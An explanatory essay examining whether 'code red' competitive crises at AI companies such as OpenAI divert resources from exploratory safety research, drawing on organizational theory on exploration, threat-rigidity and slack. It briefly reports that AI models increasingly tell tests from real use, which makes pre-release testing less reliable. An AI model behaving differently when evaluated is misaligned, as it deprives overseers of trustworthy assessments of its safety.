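# Do competitive crises at AI companies cut exploratory safety research?

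## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

On December 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" and moving resources to the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Google had released a strong competing model, Gemini 3, two weeks earlier. Goldman reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025) that advertising and other projects would have to wait.

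A code red is a company's internal declaration that staff should put one urgent goal ahead of other work. Google declared one after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI has declared them over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and over Claude, the model of its rival Anthropic. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that a code red was a way to "define things that can be deprioritized". AI companies also employ people to work on safety, which means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of that work helps to get the next model released, and the worry is that companies will put off the rest during a code red.

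Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four steps:

1. A rival advances, for example by releasing a model that outperforms the company's own.
2. The company's leaders treat the advance as a threat to its position. A dated event that leaders take this way is a competitive shock.
3. Leaders concentrate attention, staff and computing power on the product or model under threat.
4. Safety research with no use in the next release loses people, computing power ("compute", in the industry's shorthand) or the freedom to publish.

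Any step in this chain may fail to happen. Leaders may ignore a rival's release, or they may respond by pausing commercial side projects without cutting research. The delayed projects named in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) were AI agents and advertising, neither of which is safety research. Whether research "loses" should be judged against what it would have received if the rival had not advanced, which nobody can observe directly. A safety team can be worse off by this measure even if its budget rises, and it can shrink for reasons unrelated to any rival.

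### Exploration and exploitation

The reason to expect trouble at the last step comes from James March, an organization theorist at Stanford. His 1991 paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, separates two ways an organization can use its resources. Exploration is the search for new possibilities through experiment, risk taking and discovery. Exploitation is the refinement and use of what already works, and includes production, efficiency and implementation. An organization needs both, because one that only explores piles up undeveloped ideas and gets good at nothing, while one that only exploits can settle into a way of working well short of the best available. But exploration and exploitation draw on the same scarce resources.

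March held that exploration is the more vulnerable of the two because its returns are "systematically less certain, more remote in time", and tend to turn up far from the people who did the work. A team that makes a chatbot answer faster can see within days whether users like the change. A team that studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves may work for years and find that its method fails. If the method succeeds, the benefit may go to another team, working on a model that does not exist yet. March's own example compared product development with basic research.

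The quick feedback from exploitation also compounds. Practice makes an organization better at a task, better performance brings rewards, and the rewards bring more practice. Exploration can therefore decline even if no manager dislikes it. March thought this drift could be self-destructive, because an organization must keep exploring to do well in the long run. *Exploration and Exploitation in Product Innovation*, a later article that tests March's ideas on data about innovations, adds that exploration is riskier and less routine than exploitation.

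Some choices between the two are explicit, such as a decision to invest in one project over another. March found others implicit in incentive systems, in how managers set targets, and in the procedures by which organizations build up and run down slack (resources beyond what they need for current output). Safety research could therefore shrink without any memo ordering it, so the absence of such a memo is only weak evidence that it didn't.

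March noted that what is good for an organization may not be good for the society around it. The reverse is also true, which puts safety research at a further disadvantage. If the research prevents a disaster, most of those who benefit are outside the company, and rivals can copy a published method for free. A company that weighs only its own returns would therefore underfund exploratory safety research even without a competitive crisis.

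The same paper by March also has a small model of competition for first place, in which competition does not always favor exploitation. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a bell curve with an average and a spread. If N rivals and one further organization all have the same curve, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of coming first. If that one organization then changes its curve, only the average matters against a single rival. A higher average wins more than half the time, whatever the spread. Against several rivals, a wider spread also helps, because the winner is likely to have had an exceptionally good draw. The more rivals there are, the more the spread matters, and as their number approaches infinity, the average becomes irrelevant. March concluded that when only first place counts, several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort, even though their average result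 is worse.

A company with a handful of strong rivals thus has a competitive reason to keep some long shots going during a crisis. But in the model, that reason applies only to long shots that could help the company win, such as an odd idea for training a better AI model. Most research on whether a future AI model can be trusted would help a company win only indirectly, if at all. This reasoning leads to a checkable prediction that a code red should hurt exploratory safety research more than exploratory research in general.

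### Two kinds of safety work

Safety research is exploratory when its results are uncertain, distant and not needed for the next release. In an experiment published in December 2023, for example, OpenAI researchers tried to use a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, as a stand-in for people controlling machines smarter than themselves. Another example is interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a model's internal calculations what it has learned and why it gives the answers it does. Much of this work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

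Release-bound safety work is the testing, safeguarding and reporting that a company must do to launch a particular model. For example, staff test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and if they cannot rule it out, others build safeguards. This happened at several companies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

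Release-bound work can grow while exploratory work shrinks because different things drive them. Every launch needs a new round of testing, so a company that answers a rival by releasing models faster has more testing to do. Outside expectations also add to release-bound work. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and they note that a few jurisdictions are making some such practices legal requirements. A company that skips a required test may have to delay its launch, but it can postpone an interpretability project by a year without delaying any launch.

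The same people can often do both exploratory research and pre-release testing. If a company moves ten researchers from interpretability to pre-release testing, its safety headcount stays the same. Total safety spending or headcount is therefore not enough to show whether the company cut exploratory research.

The boundary between exploratory research and pre-release safety work does blur. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. A company that wants reliable tests may then need research that would have looked exploratory a few years earlier. In that case, pressure to release could lead the company to fund exploratory work.

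### What a safety team has to lose

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, depend on researchers and on specialized chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Some of this capacity serves users, and the rest goes to research and development.

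Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. These figures are rough because they rest on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, and partly on projections. By 2025 the two uses took about equal shares of OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, with less than a third going to serving customers, as Downing reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&amp;D* (2026).

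Most of the research share goes to work other than training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 23 and 12 percent. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that are never released. Exploratory safety research has to get its compute from this remainder. It uses discretionary compute, the computing power that a company has not already committed to serving users or training its main models, and competes for it with experiments meant to improve the next model.

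How that competition works inside a company is mostly hidden, but reporting on OpenAI gives some idea. Its leaders set a compute budget for each team and revise it every quarter. Between those reviews, a team with a new project can ask for extra "flex" compute, which senior executives approve or refuse, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that compute had been scarce for years, that people on every team depend on it for their productivity, and that the arguments over allocating it are the most intense the company has. He was explaining why OpenAI was buying so much capacity, so he had some reason to stress the shortage, but his account fits the rest of the record.

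A safety team can therefore lose resources in ways that may not show on an organization chart. Its quarterly budget might stay flat while its experiments get more expensive. An executive might turn down its request for extra chips. A manager might lend two of its best engineers to a product launch for six weeks, and they come back after twelve.

### Signs and rival explanations

Outsiders can look for four signs that a company has cut exploratory safety research. The most direct is a drop in the compute it gives safety teams, but companies almost never publish that figure. Even an explicit promise may give no usable baseline. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to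 that amount. One of them added that nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or mostly in the fourth year.

Staff movements are a second sign. Resignations often become public, but temporary reassignments, which one would expect in a crisis that lasts weeks, seldom do. The dissolution of a team is the easiest sign to see and the hardest to interpret. Anyone can count published papers, the last of the four signs. But papers appear months after the work, and a company that guards its results more closely may publish less while doing just as much research. That would support the part of the claim about freedom to publish, but would not show whether exploratory research had lost people or compute.

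Each sign can also have causes other than a competitive shock. Leaders may disagree with their researchers about what is worth studying. After Superalignment ended in May 2024, Altman and Brockman defended an approach that gave much higher priority to testing models under development than to theoretical work on making future models safe. They may have sincerely believed in this approach, even if it was wrong. If that belief explains a cut, the cut should not depend on what rivals do, and it should outlast the crisis.

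Growth in a company's total computing capacity can also make it hard to tell whether safety research has been cut. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If a safety team's share had fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent over that year, its capacity would still have grown from the equivalent of about 7,700 chips to about 17,400. Whether that is a cut depends partly on how much compute the team's experiments need, since research on the newest models takes more compute as the models get bigger.

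A planned share offering gives managers a reason other than competition to cut work that has no near-term return. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* predicted that OpenAI would file as well and that public investors would want more predictable economics. This explanation is hard to separate from competition, because AI companies raise money largely to keep up with one another.

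In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Such a merger might bring safety researchers closer to the models they study, or it might take away their separate budget. People also leave for personal reasons or for a better offer. Goldman noted that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had gone to two rival laboratories by late 2025, so a safety researcher's exit may be part of a general outflow. Some leave because they have already lost faith in the company's priorities, so their departure is a response to an earlier change.

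Timing is the best way to tell these explanations apart. If a safety team was already being refused compute before a rival's release, the release did not start the problem. Five of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, while another said the problems had been there from the start. Neither account dates the problems from a rival's advance. The best evidence for the claim would be a fall in exploratory safety research soon after a competitive shock, while safety work tied to releases and exploratory work on improving models held steady. If everything except the main product lost resources equally, the shock would have hurt safety research without singling it out. It would count against the claim if safety teams kept their people and compute through a code red.

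A reorganization alone does not show a cut. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models could pose catastrophic risks (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). To tell whether safety work lost anything, one would need to know where the members went, what they work on now and how much compute they have. Even if the team did dissolve, its work was largely tied to model releases, so the change would be weak evidence about exploratory research.

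## Does a threat narrow what an organization pays attention to?

The third step of the claim is that leaders who see a threat concentrate attention, staff and compute on the product at risk. Management researchers were studying threatened organizations long before AI companies existed, and they have two opposing predictions. A threatened organization either narrows its attention and falls back on what it knows, or searches harder and takes more risks.

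### Threat-rigidity

The first prediction is the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981. They defined a threat as an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. According to Psych Safety's summary of their paper, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, people under threat take in less information because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. Fewer and more senior people also make the decisions. With less information and fewer decision makers, the organization falls back on the response it has practiced most. *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) adds, in its account of the theory, that the organization also saves resources.

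A competitive threat might first narrow an AI company's attention by changing the chief executive's schedule. An executive who holds a daily meeting about the chatbot will regularly hear about response times and user numbers, but will hear about a three-year alignment project only if somebody brings it up.

Staw and colleagues thought the same process ran in individuals, groups and whole organizations. They predicted that when members of a group blame an outsider for a threat and think they can prevail, they pull together, support their leaders and press one another to agree. They also ignore unusual solutions and play down dissent. If they blame their own group's failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, leaders lose influence and dissent comes into the open. A rival's strong release is an outside threat, and staff at a leading AI company probably expect to catch up. The theory therefore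 predicts that they would rally behind their leaders, and that a safety researcher who questioned the new priority would find it harder to be heard.

According to the 1981 paper, rigidity does harm under radical change, when past learning no longer applies. When conditions change by small steps, an old response that worked before may be exactly right. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later literature review for emergency managers, came to much the same view. A rival's better chatbot may well be a small step, and a company that responds by doing more of what it does well could be acting sensibly. But familiar safety methods would be the wrong ones to fall back on if newer models behave in ways that older tests miss, as they may when models can tell a test from real use.

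Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier studies and collected no data of their own. For individuals they relied largely on stress experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, for groups on research into cohesion and conformity, and for organizations on studies of crisis and retrenchment. Researchers in these fields defined threat and control in overlapping but different ways. Staw and colleagues said this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Their paper makes a good case that individuals, groups and organizations respond to threat alike, but does not prove it.

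*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than four decades of work on threat-rigidity theory for the *Journal of Management*. The reviewers found that scholars in many fields use the theory without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments, and have done little to develop it. They left open for future research which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. We therefore can't conclude from the theory alone that a rival's model release is the kind of threat that produces rigidity.

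Rigidity can also come from inside a company. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young, fast-growing Australian firms during the global financial crisis. The firms were under internal stress that had little to do with outside events, and the study suggests that rigid management can add to a crisis as well as result from one. The sample is small, but AI companies have also grown very fast, so some of the tightening that follows a rival's release may be caused by growth rather than by the release.

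### A company before, during and after a downsizing

Amabile and Conti studied how a threat affects creative work by surveying employees of an American electronics company with more than 30,000 staff. They had first asked employees about their working conditions in January 1993, as part of an earlier study. About four months later, the chairman announced a restructuring and blamed disappointing profits and a radical shift in the company's main market. The company planned to cut its workforce by 12 to 15 percent. The researchers surveyed employees again in July 1994, when the cuts were about 60 percent complete, in December 1994, as the cuts were ending, and in May 1995. Over the four rounds, 754 people took part.

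In their questionnaire, employees rate 78 statements about the workplace from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true). The table gives average scores from Amabile and Conti. Higher scores are better except in the last row, which covers obstacles such as internal politics, harsh criticism of new ideas and avoidance of risk.

| Scale | Jan 1993 (before) | July 1994 (during) | Dec 1994 (end) | May 1995 (after) |
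|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Productivity | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| Freedom | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Sufficient resources | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.89 |
| Challenging work | 2.95 | 2.64 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Work group support | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
| Encouragement from the organization | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Organizational impediments | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

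Five months after the cuts ended, productivity was almost back to its old level, and employees rated their resources and freedom slightly above the baseline. Creativity had regained only half of what it lost, and challenging work and support from colleagues were still well below the baseline, so a manager who watched only output and budgets would have missed these losses.

These are employees' opinions of their own work, so the researchers also looked for a more objective measure. They compared the year the downsizing began with the year it ended. The number of employees fell by 15 percent. Patent applications fell by 12 percent, but they take a long time to prepare and so lag behind the work. Invention disclosures, the reports employees file when they think they have invented something, fell by 24 percent, or about 11 percent per remaining employee. The researchers call this evidence suggestive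 because they had only two yearly totals to compare.

In a study of job cuts, whether people expected more cuts and whether their work group had stayed together predicted how creative they thought their work was, but the cuts they had already been through in their own departments did not. An AI company in a code red is usually growing, but lending researchers to a product team for two months breaks up work groups even if nobody loses a job. People in the study whose groups were less stable also reported less risk taking and less focus in their own work. These links were weak, and the three measures of downsizing together explained about 4 percent of the variation in creativity scores.

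The study also can't show that the downsizing caused the decline. It covers one company, and each round surveyed a different random sample, so the people who answered in 1995 were those who had stayed. Amabile and Conti didn't test threat-rigidity directly either. They suggested afterwards that it might fit because tighter control would reduce freedom, saving money would reduce resources, and restricting information would reduce encouragement. Scores for freedom, resources and encouragement all fell during the cuts.

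### The case that trouble makes companies search

The opposing prediction, that a threat prompts an organization to look for new ideas, goes back to Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They argued that managers judge results against an aspiration level, a target based on the organization's own past results and those of similar organizations. While results are above the target, managers see little reason to change anything. When results fall below it, they start looking for a solution, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. On this view, a rival's success can prompt a search by raising the target.

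Prospect theory gives a psychological reason to expect the same. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that people become more willing to gamble when they face a loss. In one problem, people chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), but 92 percent took it because it offered a chance of losing nothing. When the same amounts were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000. A company that has just lost its lead is in a similar position to someone facing a loss, so a long shot that might win the lead back should look more attractive than it did before.

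Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, used data from shipbuilding firms to test the prediction that managers spend more on research and development (R&D) when performance is low, and are readier to launch the resulting innovations. High performance did reduce both R&D intensity, which is R&D spending relative to a company's size, and the number of innovations launched. *Problematic search slack search and institutional logic in corporate R&D strategy* found that Taiwanese electronics firms also raised R&D investment after poor results. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst*, cites several studies in which firms raised R&D when performance fell below their aspirations and cut it when performance rose above them.

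Gentry counts Greve's study among these, but Greve later cited it, in *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006), as an example of work that found no effect on risk taking below the aspiration level. If so, his study of shipbuilders shows that success makes companies search less, which is weaker than showing that failure makes them search more. Audia and Greve found only six studies in which performance below the aspiration level affected companies' risk taking. Four found more risk taking and two found less.

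Findings from the broader research on how organizations respond to their results also vary and sometimes conflict, according to *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a meta-analytic review. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, another meta-analysis, found stronger evidence that results affect how much organizations search than how much they change. A later version, which pools 263 estimates from 156 studies, concludes that the response depends on the context and the outcome researchers measure.

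Even if the optimistic prediction is right, exploratory safety research may not benefit, because problemistic search starts from a particular problem. Cyert and March expected managers to look first near the symptom and near what the organization already does. If the problem is that a rival's model writes better code, the company will look for ways to make its own model write better code. Greve (2007) also expected problemistic search to affect exploration and exploitation differently, because exploration is riskier. The problem most likely to set off a search for better safety methods is a safety failure, not a rival's release.

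### How close to failure, and compared with whom

Audia and Greve tried to settle the dispute by asking what managers pay attention to. Drawing on March and Zur Shapira, they assumed that managers focus on either the target they have missed or the point at which the company would fail, whichever is closer. Managers focused on a missed target may take risks to reach it, but those focused on failure avoid risks that the company might not survive. Large companies can survive more bad years, so Audia and Greve expected their managers to focus on the target and take risks.

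They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. The risk was expanding a factory, which is expensive and hard to undo if demand falls. The smallest company had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. As performance fell further below a company's own recent level, small companies expanded less, while large ones either expanded more or showed no clear response, depending on the measure. Their estimates for one measure imply that a return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) 10 percentage points below target goes with about 7 percent less machinery at the smallest company and about 30 percent more at the largest.

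By this reasoning, Google, which has a very profitable advertising business, should respond more boldly to a competitive shock than a young company that needs new investors every year. But Audia and Greve also compared each shipbuilder with the average of the others, and found that falling behind the others had no significant effect on expansion. This makes the study harder to apply to AI companies, because a competitive shock consists of falling behind others. Audia and Greve suggest that managers compare their company with rivals they see as similar, and that shipbuilders did not see their rivals that way. Greve had earlier found strong effects in radio broadcasting, where stations are more alike. AI companies are probably closer to the radio stations, since they publish scores on the same tests and sell similar chatbots.

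The severity of the shortfall may matter too. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Underperformance Duration on Firms' Responses to Performance Feedback*, followed 1,296 Chinese manufacturers from 2010 to 2019. They measured performance by return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of total assets. The best-fitting performance target gave 80 percent of the weight to other firms in the industry and 20 percent to the company's own history. R&D as a share of sales rose as companies fell further below this target, peaked at a shortfall of about 19 percentage points, and then fell. Threat-rigidity would take over from problemistic search beyond that peak.

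Few companies had a shortfall large enough to reach the peak. The average shortfall was 1.7 points, counting companies on or above target as zero, so for nearly all of them a worse result went with more R&D. The increase was small, though. In the model, R&D at the peak is about a quarter of a percentage point of sales higher than with no shortfall, and the average company spent 4.4 percent. Part of that increase could occur without any extra spending, because R&D as a share of sales rises if sales fall and spending stays the same. Liu and colleagues also excluded the firms under the greatest threat, those that Chinese exchanges had marked as at risk of delisting.

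Once a company had been below target for more than about 3.6 years, the pattern reversed, and a small shortfall was associated with less R&D and a very large one with more. The study's explanation is that companies slightly below target cut R&D to prop up profits, while those far below it increase R&D in a final attempt to survive. A code red lasts weeks or months, so the short-term pattern is the relevant one, and it gives little reason to expect a fall in total R&D.

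### Spending more on fewer ideas

These studies all measure how much a company spends or builds, which is only part of what threat-rigidity covers. A shipbuilder that buys more machinery takes a big risk, but it is still building ships. Similarly, an AI company can take a large financial risk by borrowing billions of dollars for chips, but still do conservative research if it uses them to train a larger version of the model it already has.

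George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, argue that prospect theory and threat-rigidity deal with different kinds of threat. Prospect theory is about losing something definite, such as money, while threat-rigidity is about losing control, when managers no longer know what their actions will lead to. George and colleagues expect managers to take risks when resources are threatened and to fall back on accepted practice when control is threatened. They cite a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it might lose funding, and activist organizations that took on the structures their supporters expected in order to keep control. In surveys they review, managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat were only moderately correlated, at 0.50 to 0.56. The article is theoretical and mainly about how organizations keep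 their legitimacy. A rival's release may threaten an AI company in both ways, since it can take away customers and leave managers unsure what will work next.

A company that faces both threats at once might spend more freely but become more rigid in everything else. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert reported this combination at American newspapers. He compared how several of them responded to digital media as readers and advertisers began moving online. He separated two kinds of inertia that earlier writers had treated as one: resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization spends money on, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how it works once the money is available.

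Newspaper managers were slow to invest in online publishing until they saw the internet as a threat to their main business. They then invested heavily, overcoming their resource rigidity, or reluctance to commit money. But the same sense of threat increased routine rigidity, the tendency to keep working as before, in three ways. Senior managers took decisions away from the people running the online venture. They allowed less experimentation because they had committed a lot of money and wanted a definite plan. They also concentrated on resources the newspaper already had, such as its articles and advertising staff. The resulting websites often looked like the printed paper.

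Gilbert's account fits the findings on both sides of the dispute, because researchers who measure spending will tend to see bold responses to a threat, while those who measure information, authority and variety will tend to see rigid ones. It may also help explain why the meta-analysis found more evidence of search than of change. Gilbert's study compares a small number of cases in one industry, where the threat built up over years. It is unclear whether a threat that develops over two weeks would have the same effect, though it would leave even less time to experiment.

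If a threat narrows what an AI company pays attention to, the company can study fewer ideas after a competitive shock even as its total research spending rises. For example, a company might divide 100 units of compute equally among 20 projects. After a shock, its leaders might double the total to 200 units, give 50 to each of the four most promising projects, and end the other 16. A safety project would survive only if its link to the product were clear enough to put it among the four.

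Safety work could narrow in the same way. Leaders who feel threatened might pay for more of the tests and safeguards their company already knows how to produce, and turn down projects with untried methods. Detecting this change would require counting the separate lines of research, finding out who approves new ones, and asking how soon they have to show results. The prediction would be weakened if a company spent more on safety after a shock, kept as many unproven projects going as before, and still let researchers start new ones.

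Gilbert also found that some newspapers avoided this problem. They set up the online venture as a separate unit and involved outsiders in deciding how to respond. Executives at the parent company still saw the internet as a threat, so they kept funding the venture, while its staff could treat the internet as an opportunity. The staff had more freedom to experiment and were more likely to develop products that the printed paper had never offered.

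Newspapers' online ventures are weak evidence that AI companies should put exploratory safety research in a separate unit. Unlike an online venture that could sell advertising, a safety team has nothing to sell. Newspapers' parent companies also funded these ventures because the threat was about the internet, whereas a rival's better AI model gives executives no new reason to fund safety research. A separate unit might keep researchers from being lent to a product team or having to justify their work by the next release. However, it would still depend on the parent company for chips and access to the newest models, so the same executives could cut its research short during a crisis.

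## Why might exploratory work lose first when spare resources shrink?

Executives who need people and chips quickly will find it easiest to take those that no customer or launch date depends on. A lot of exploratory research runs on these spare resources, which are part of organizational slack, so it can lose out in a crisis even if nobody in charge thinks it unimportant.

The idea of organizational slack comes from the same 1963 book by Cyert and March that introduced problemistic search. They defined slack as the gap between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to hold together the coalition that runs it. In standard economic theory this gap should be zero, but even very successful companies keep some slack, as Suzuki (2013) notes in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*. Cyert and March thought slack steadied an organization by absorbing extra resources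 in good years, which stops managers from raising their targets too fast, and by serving as an emergency reserve in bad years. Research that runs on slack therefore uses resources that managers would draw on in an emergency such as a competitive shock.

### Money, costs, staff and time

Slack comes in several kinds, which differ mainly in how quickly managers can put them to another use. Unabsorbed slack consists of uncommitted, liquid resources, such as cash or marketable securities. Absorbed slack is built into a company's operations as excess costs, such as surplus inventory, idle machines or a large support staff. Managers can recover some of it, but slowly. *Informal Slack in Organisations* (McDonald, 2012) also describes potential slack, which a company could obtain from outside, for instance by borrowing.

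Managers sometimes deliberately keep spare staff, a form of absorbed slack, even under financial pressure. Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache (2024) studied a French wheel manufacturer with 18 permanent employees, whose chief executive aimed to have workers spend 80 percent of their hours on scheduled tasks. For two years he kept two workers who were "not absolutely necessary", although orders were weak and he had debt to repay. He wanted to be able to serve customers if business picked up, and he thought asking too much of people would be unhealthy in the long run.

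Spare time is harder to see in a company's accounts. McDonald interviewed about 30 people at six British organizations and asked what they would do first to encourage innovation if they could do anything. By far the most common answer was to provide time, and many specified unstructured time with no required output. One large spirits company appointed a full-time innovation manager to free someone from daily operations. Two years later he was still trying to shed duties from his old job because the company was short of staff.

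Formal programs for spare time have a mixed history too. The manufacturer 3M has let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects since 1948, and credits the policy with the Post-it Note. Google had a similar 20 percent rule, but its commitment has reportedly come and gone, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*

Discretionary compute at an AI company is easier to redirect than idle factory equipment, because many of the chips that run an interpretability experiment today could be used to answer users' questions tomorrow. Researchers' skills are harder to redirect than compute. If executives take the most flexible resources first, a safety team should lose compute before it loses staff, and outsiders can usually see only the loss of staff.

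### How slack keeps a project alive

If a company has chips for only one more project, and its managers compare expected results over the next quarter, they will choose a slightly faster chatbot over a long-shot alignment project. If the company has enough chips for both, the managers don't have to compare the two.

Cyert and March wrote that slack, or spare resources, funds "innovations that would not be approved in the face of scarcity" but that have strong support in some part of the organization. When resources are tight, rival groups of managers examine one another's proposals closely, and a project with uncertain results is easy to attack. A proposal only has to be good enough when resources are plentiful, and researchers call the resulting exploration slack search. Problemistic search starts from a particular failure, but slack search doesn't, so it can reach ideas unrelated to the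 current product.

Malen (2015), in *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort*, argues that slack also makes managers less likely to end an existing project before they can tell what it is worth. This matters for exploratory safety research because an unfinished project can look like a failed one from outside for a long time.

Suzuki combined these arguments to predict that slack encourages exploratory innovation and discourages exploitative innovation. A company with spare resources is under less pressure to fix its current product and has more freedom to try something else. Suzuki expected unabsorbed slack to help exploration most, because nobody has yet assigned it a purpose. Losing slack should then move a company toward exploitation, as the claim about AI companies requires. But Suzuki based these predictions on earlier research and did not test them.

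*Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026), a study of how companies use AI to innovate, offers a different hypothesis. Resource-rich firms may leave their slack idle out of inertia in a calm market, but the paper predicts that under strong competitive pressure they put it straight into experiments as a "survival response". An AI company might do this after a rival's release, but experiments meant to help it survive would probably focus on improving its models and products. Exploratory safety research could then lose computing chips to other exploratory work.

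### Too little slack and too much

*Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) is the best-known test of whether slack helps innovation. It used survey data from 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. Departments with very little slack or a great deal of it innovated less than those in between.

Nohria and Gulati explained the curve by arguing that more slack allows more experimentation but weakens discipline over projects. In a follow-up article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they wrote that too little slack discourages any experiment whose success is uncertain, while too much encourages complacency and lax controls. Whether a cut harms a safety team therefore depends on how much slack the team had before. A team with barely enough chips to test its ideas would lose experiments, but one with more chips than good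 ideas might become more careful.

Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the test with financial data on publicly traded US firms from 1993 to 2011. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. They found a similar relationship between financial slack and R&D investment to the one in the original study, and it held in economic downturns. However, because they measured R&D investment rather than the innovation it produced, their result can't show whether the extra money paid for good research, or for exploration at all.

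The evidence for the falling side of the curve is weaker than the evidence for the rising side. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, notes that the evidence for harm at very high levels of slack rests on a few extreme observations. Without them, extra slack might bring smaller and smaller benefits rather than harm. Lewis also found that researchers often count all of a company's cash as slack, including money already set aside for a planned expense.

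Research on risk taking is even less settled. Suzuki cites studies in which companies with more slack took more risks, others in which they took fewer, and at least one that found a U-shaped relationship, the reverse of Nohria and Gulati's curve. Some researchers think slack doesn't directly affect risk taking but gives managers more freedom to do what they already prefer. If they are right, whether spare chips go to safety research would depend on how much the executives in charge care about safety.

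Another problem with most of these studies is that slack and innovation can each cause the other. A company with a successful invention earns more money and then has more slack. In a survey, a manager whose department is doing well may describe it as both comfortable and inventive. Comparing departments with different amounts of slack also doesn't directly show what happens when one department loses half its slack in a month, which is closer to what a code red might do.

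*Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2013 study by Natividad that used unexpectedly successful projects to isolate the effect of extra money. Firms with a windfall started more projects, but they tried to copy what had just succeeded, and failed. Spare resources may be necessary for exploration but not enough to cause it.

### What happens when people have more time

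Agrawal and colleagues studied spare time by comparing weeks when colleges were on break with ordinary weeks, using 165,410 projects launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015. College calendars don't depend on how inventive a city has been lately, so reverse causation is much less of a worry here than in the studies of money.

Their model assumes that a project's value is the quality of the idea multiplied by the effort put into it:

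value = q × e

In the model, effort e has a cost of ½ce², where c is high when people are busy with other work. A person who weighs value against cost will put effort e = q/c into an idea of quality q, which makes the project worth q²/c. If c doubles, both the effort on each idea and the project's value halve. Launching any project takes a minimum effort m, so an idea is worth launching only if q is at least ½cm. Doubling c therefore doubles the quality an idea needs. As people get busier, they drop their weaker ideas and put less effort into the rest.

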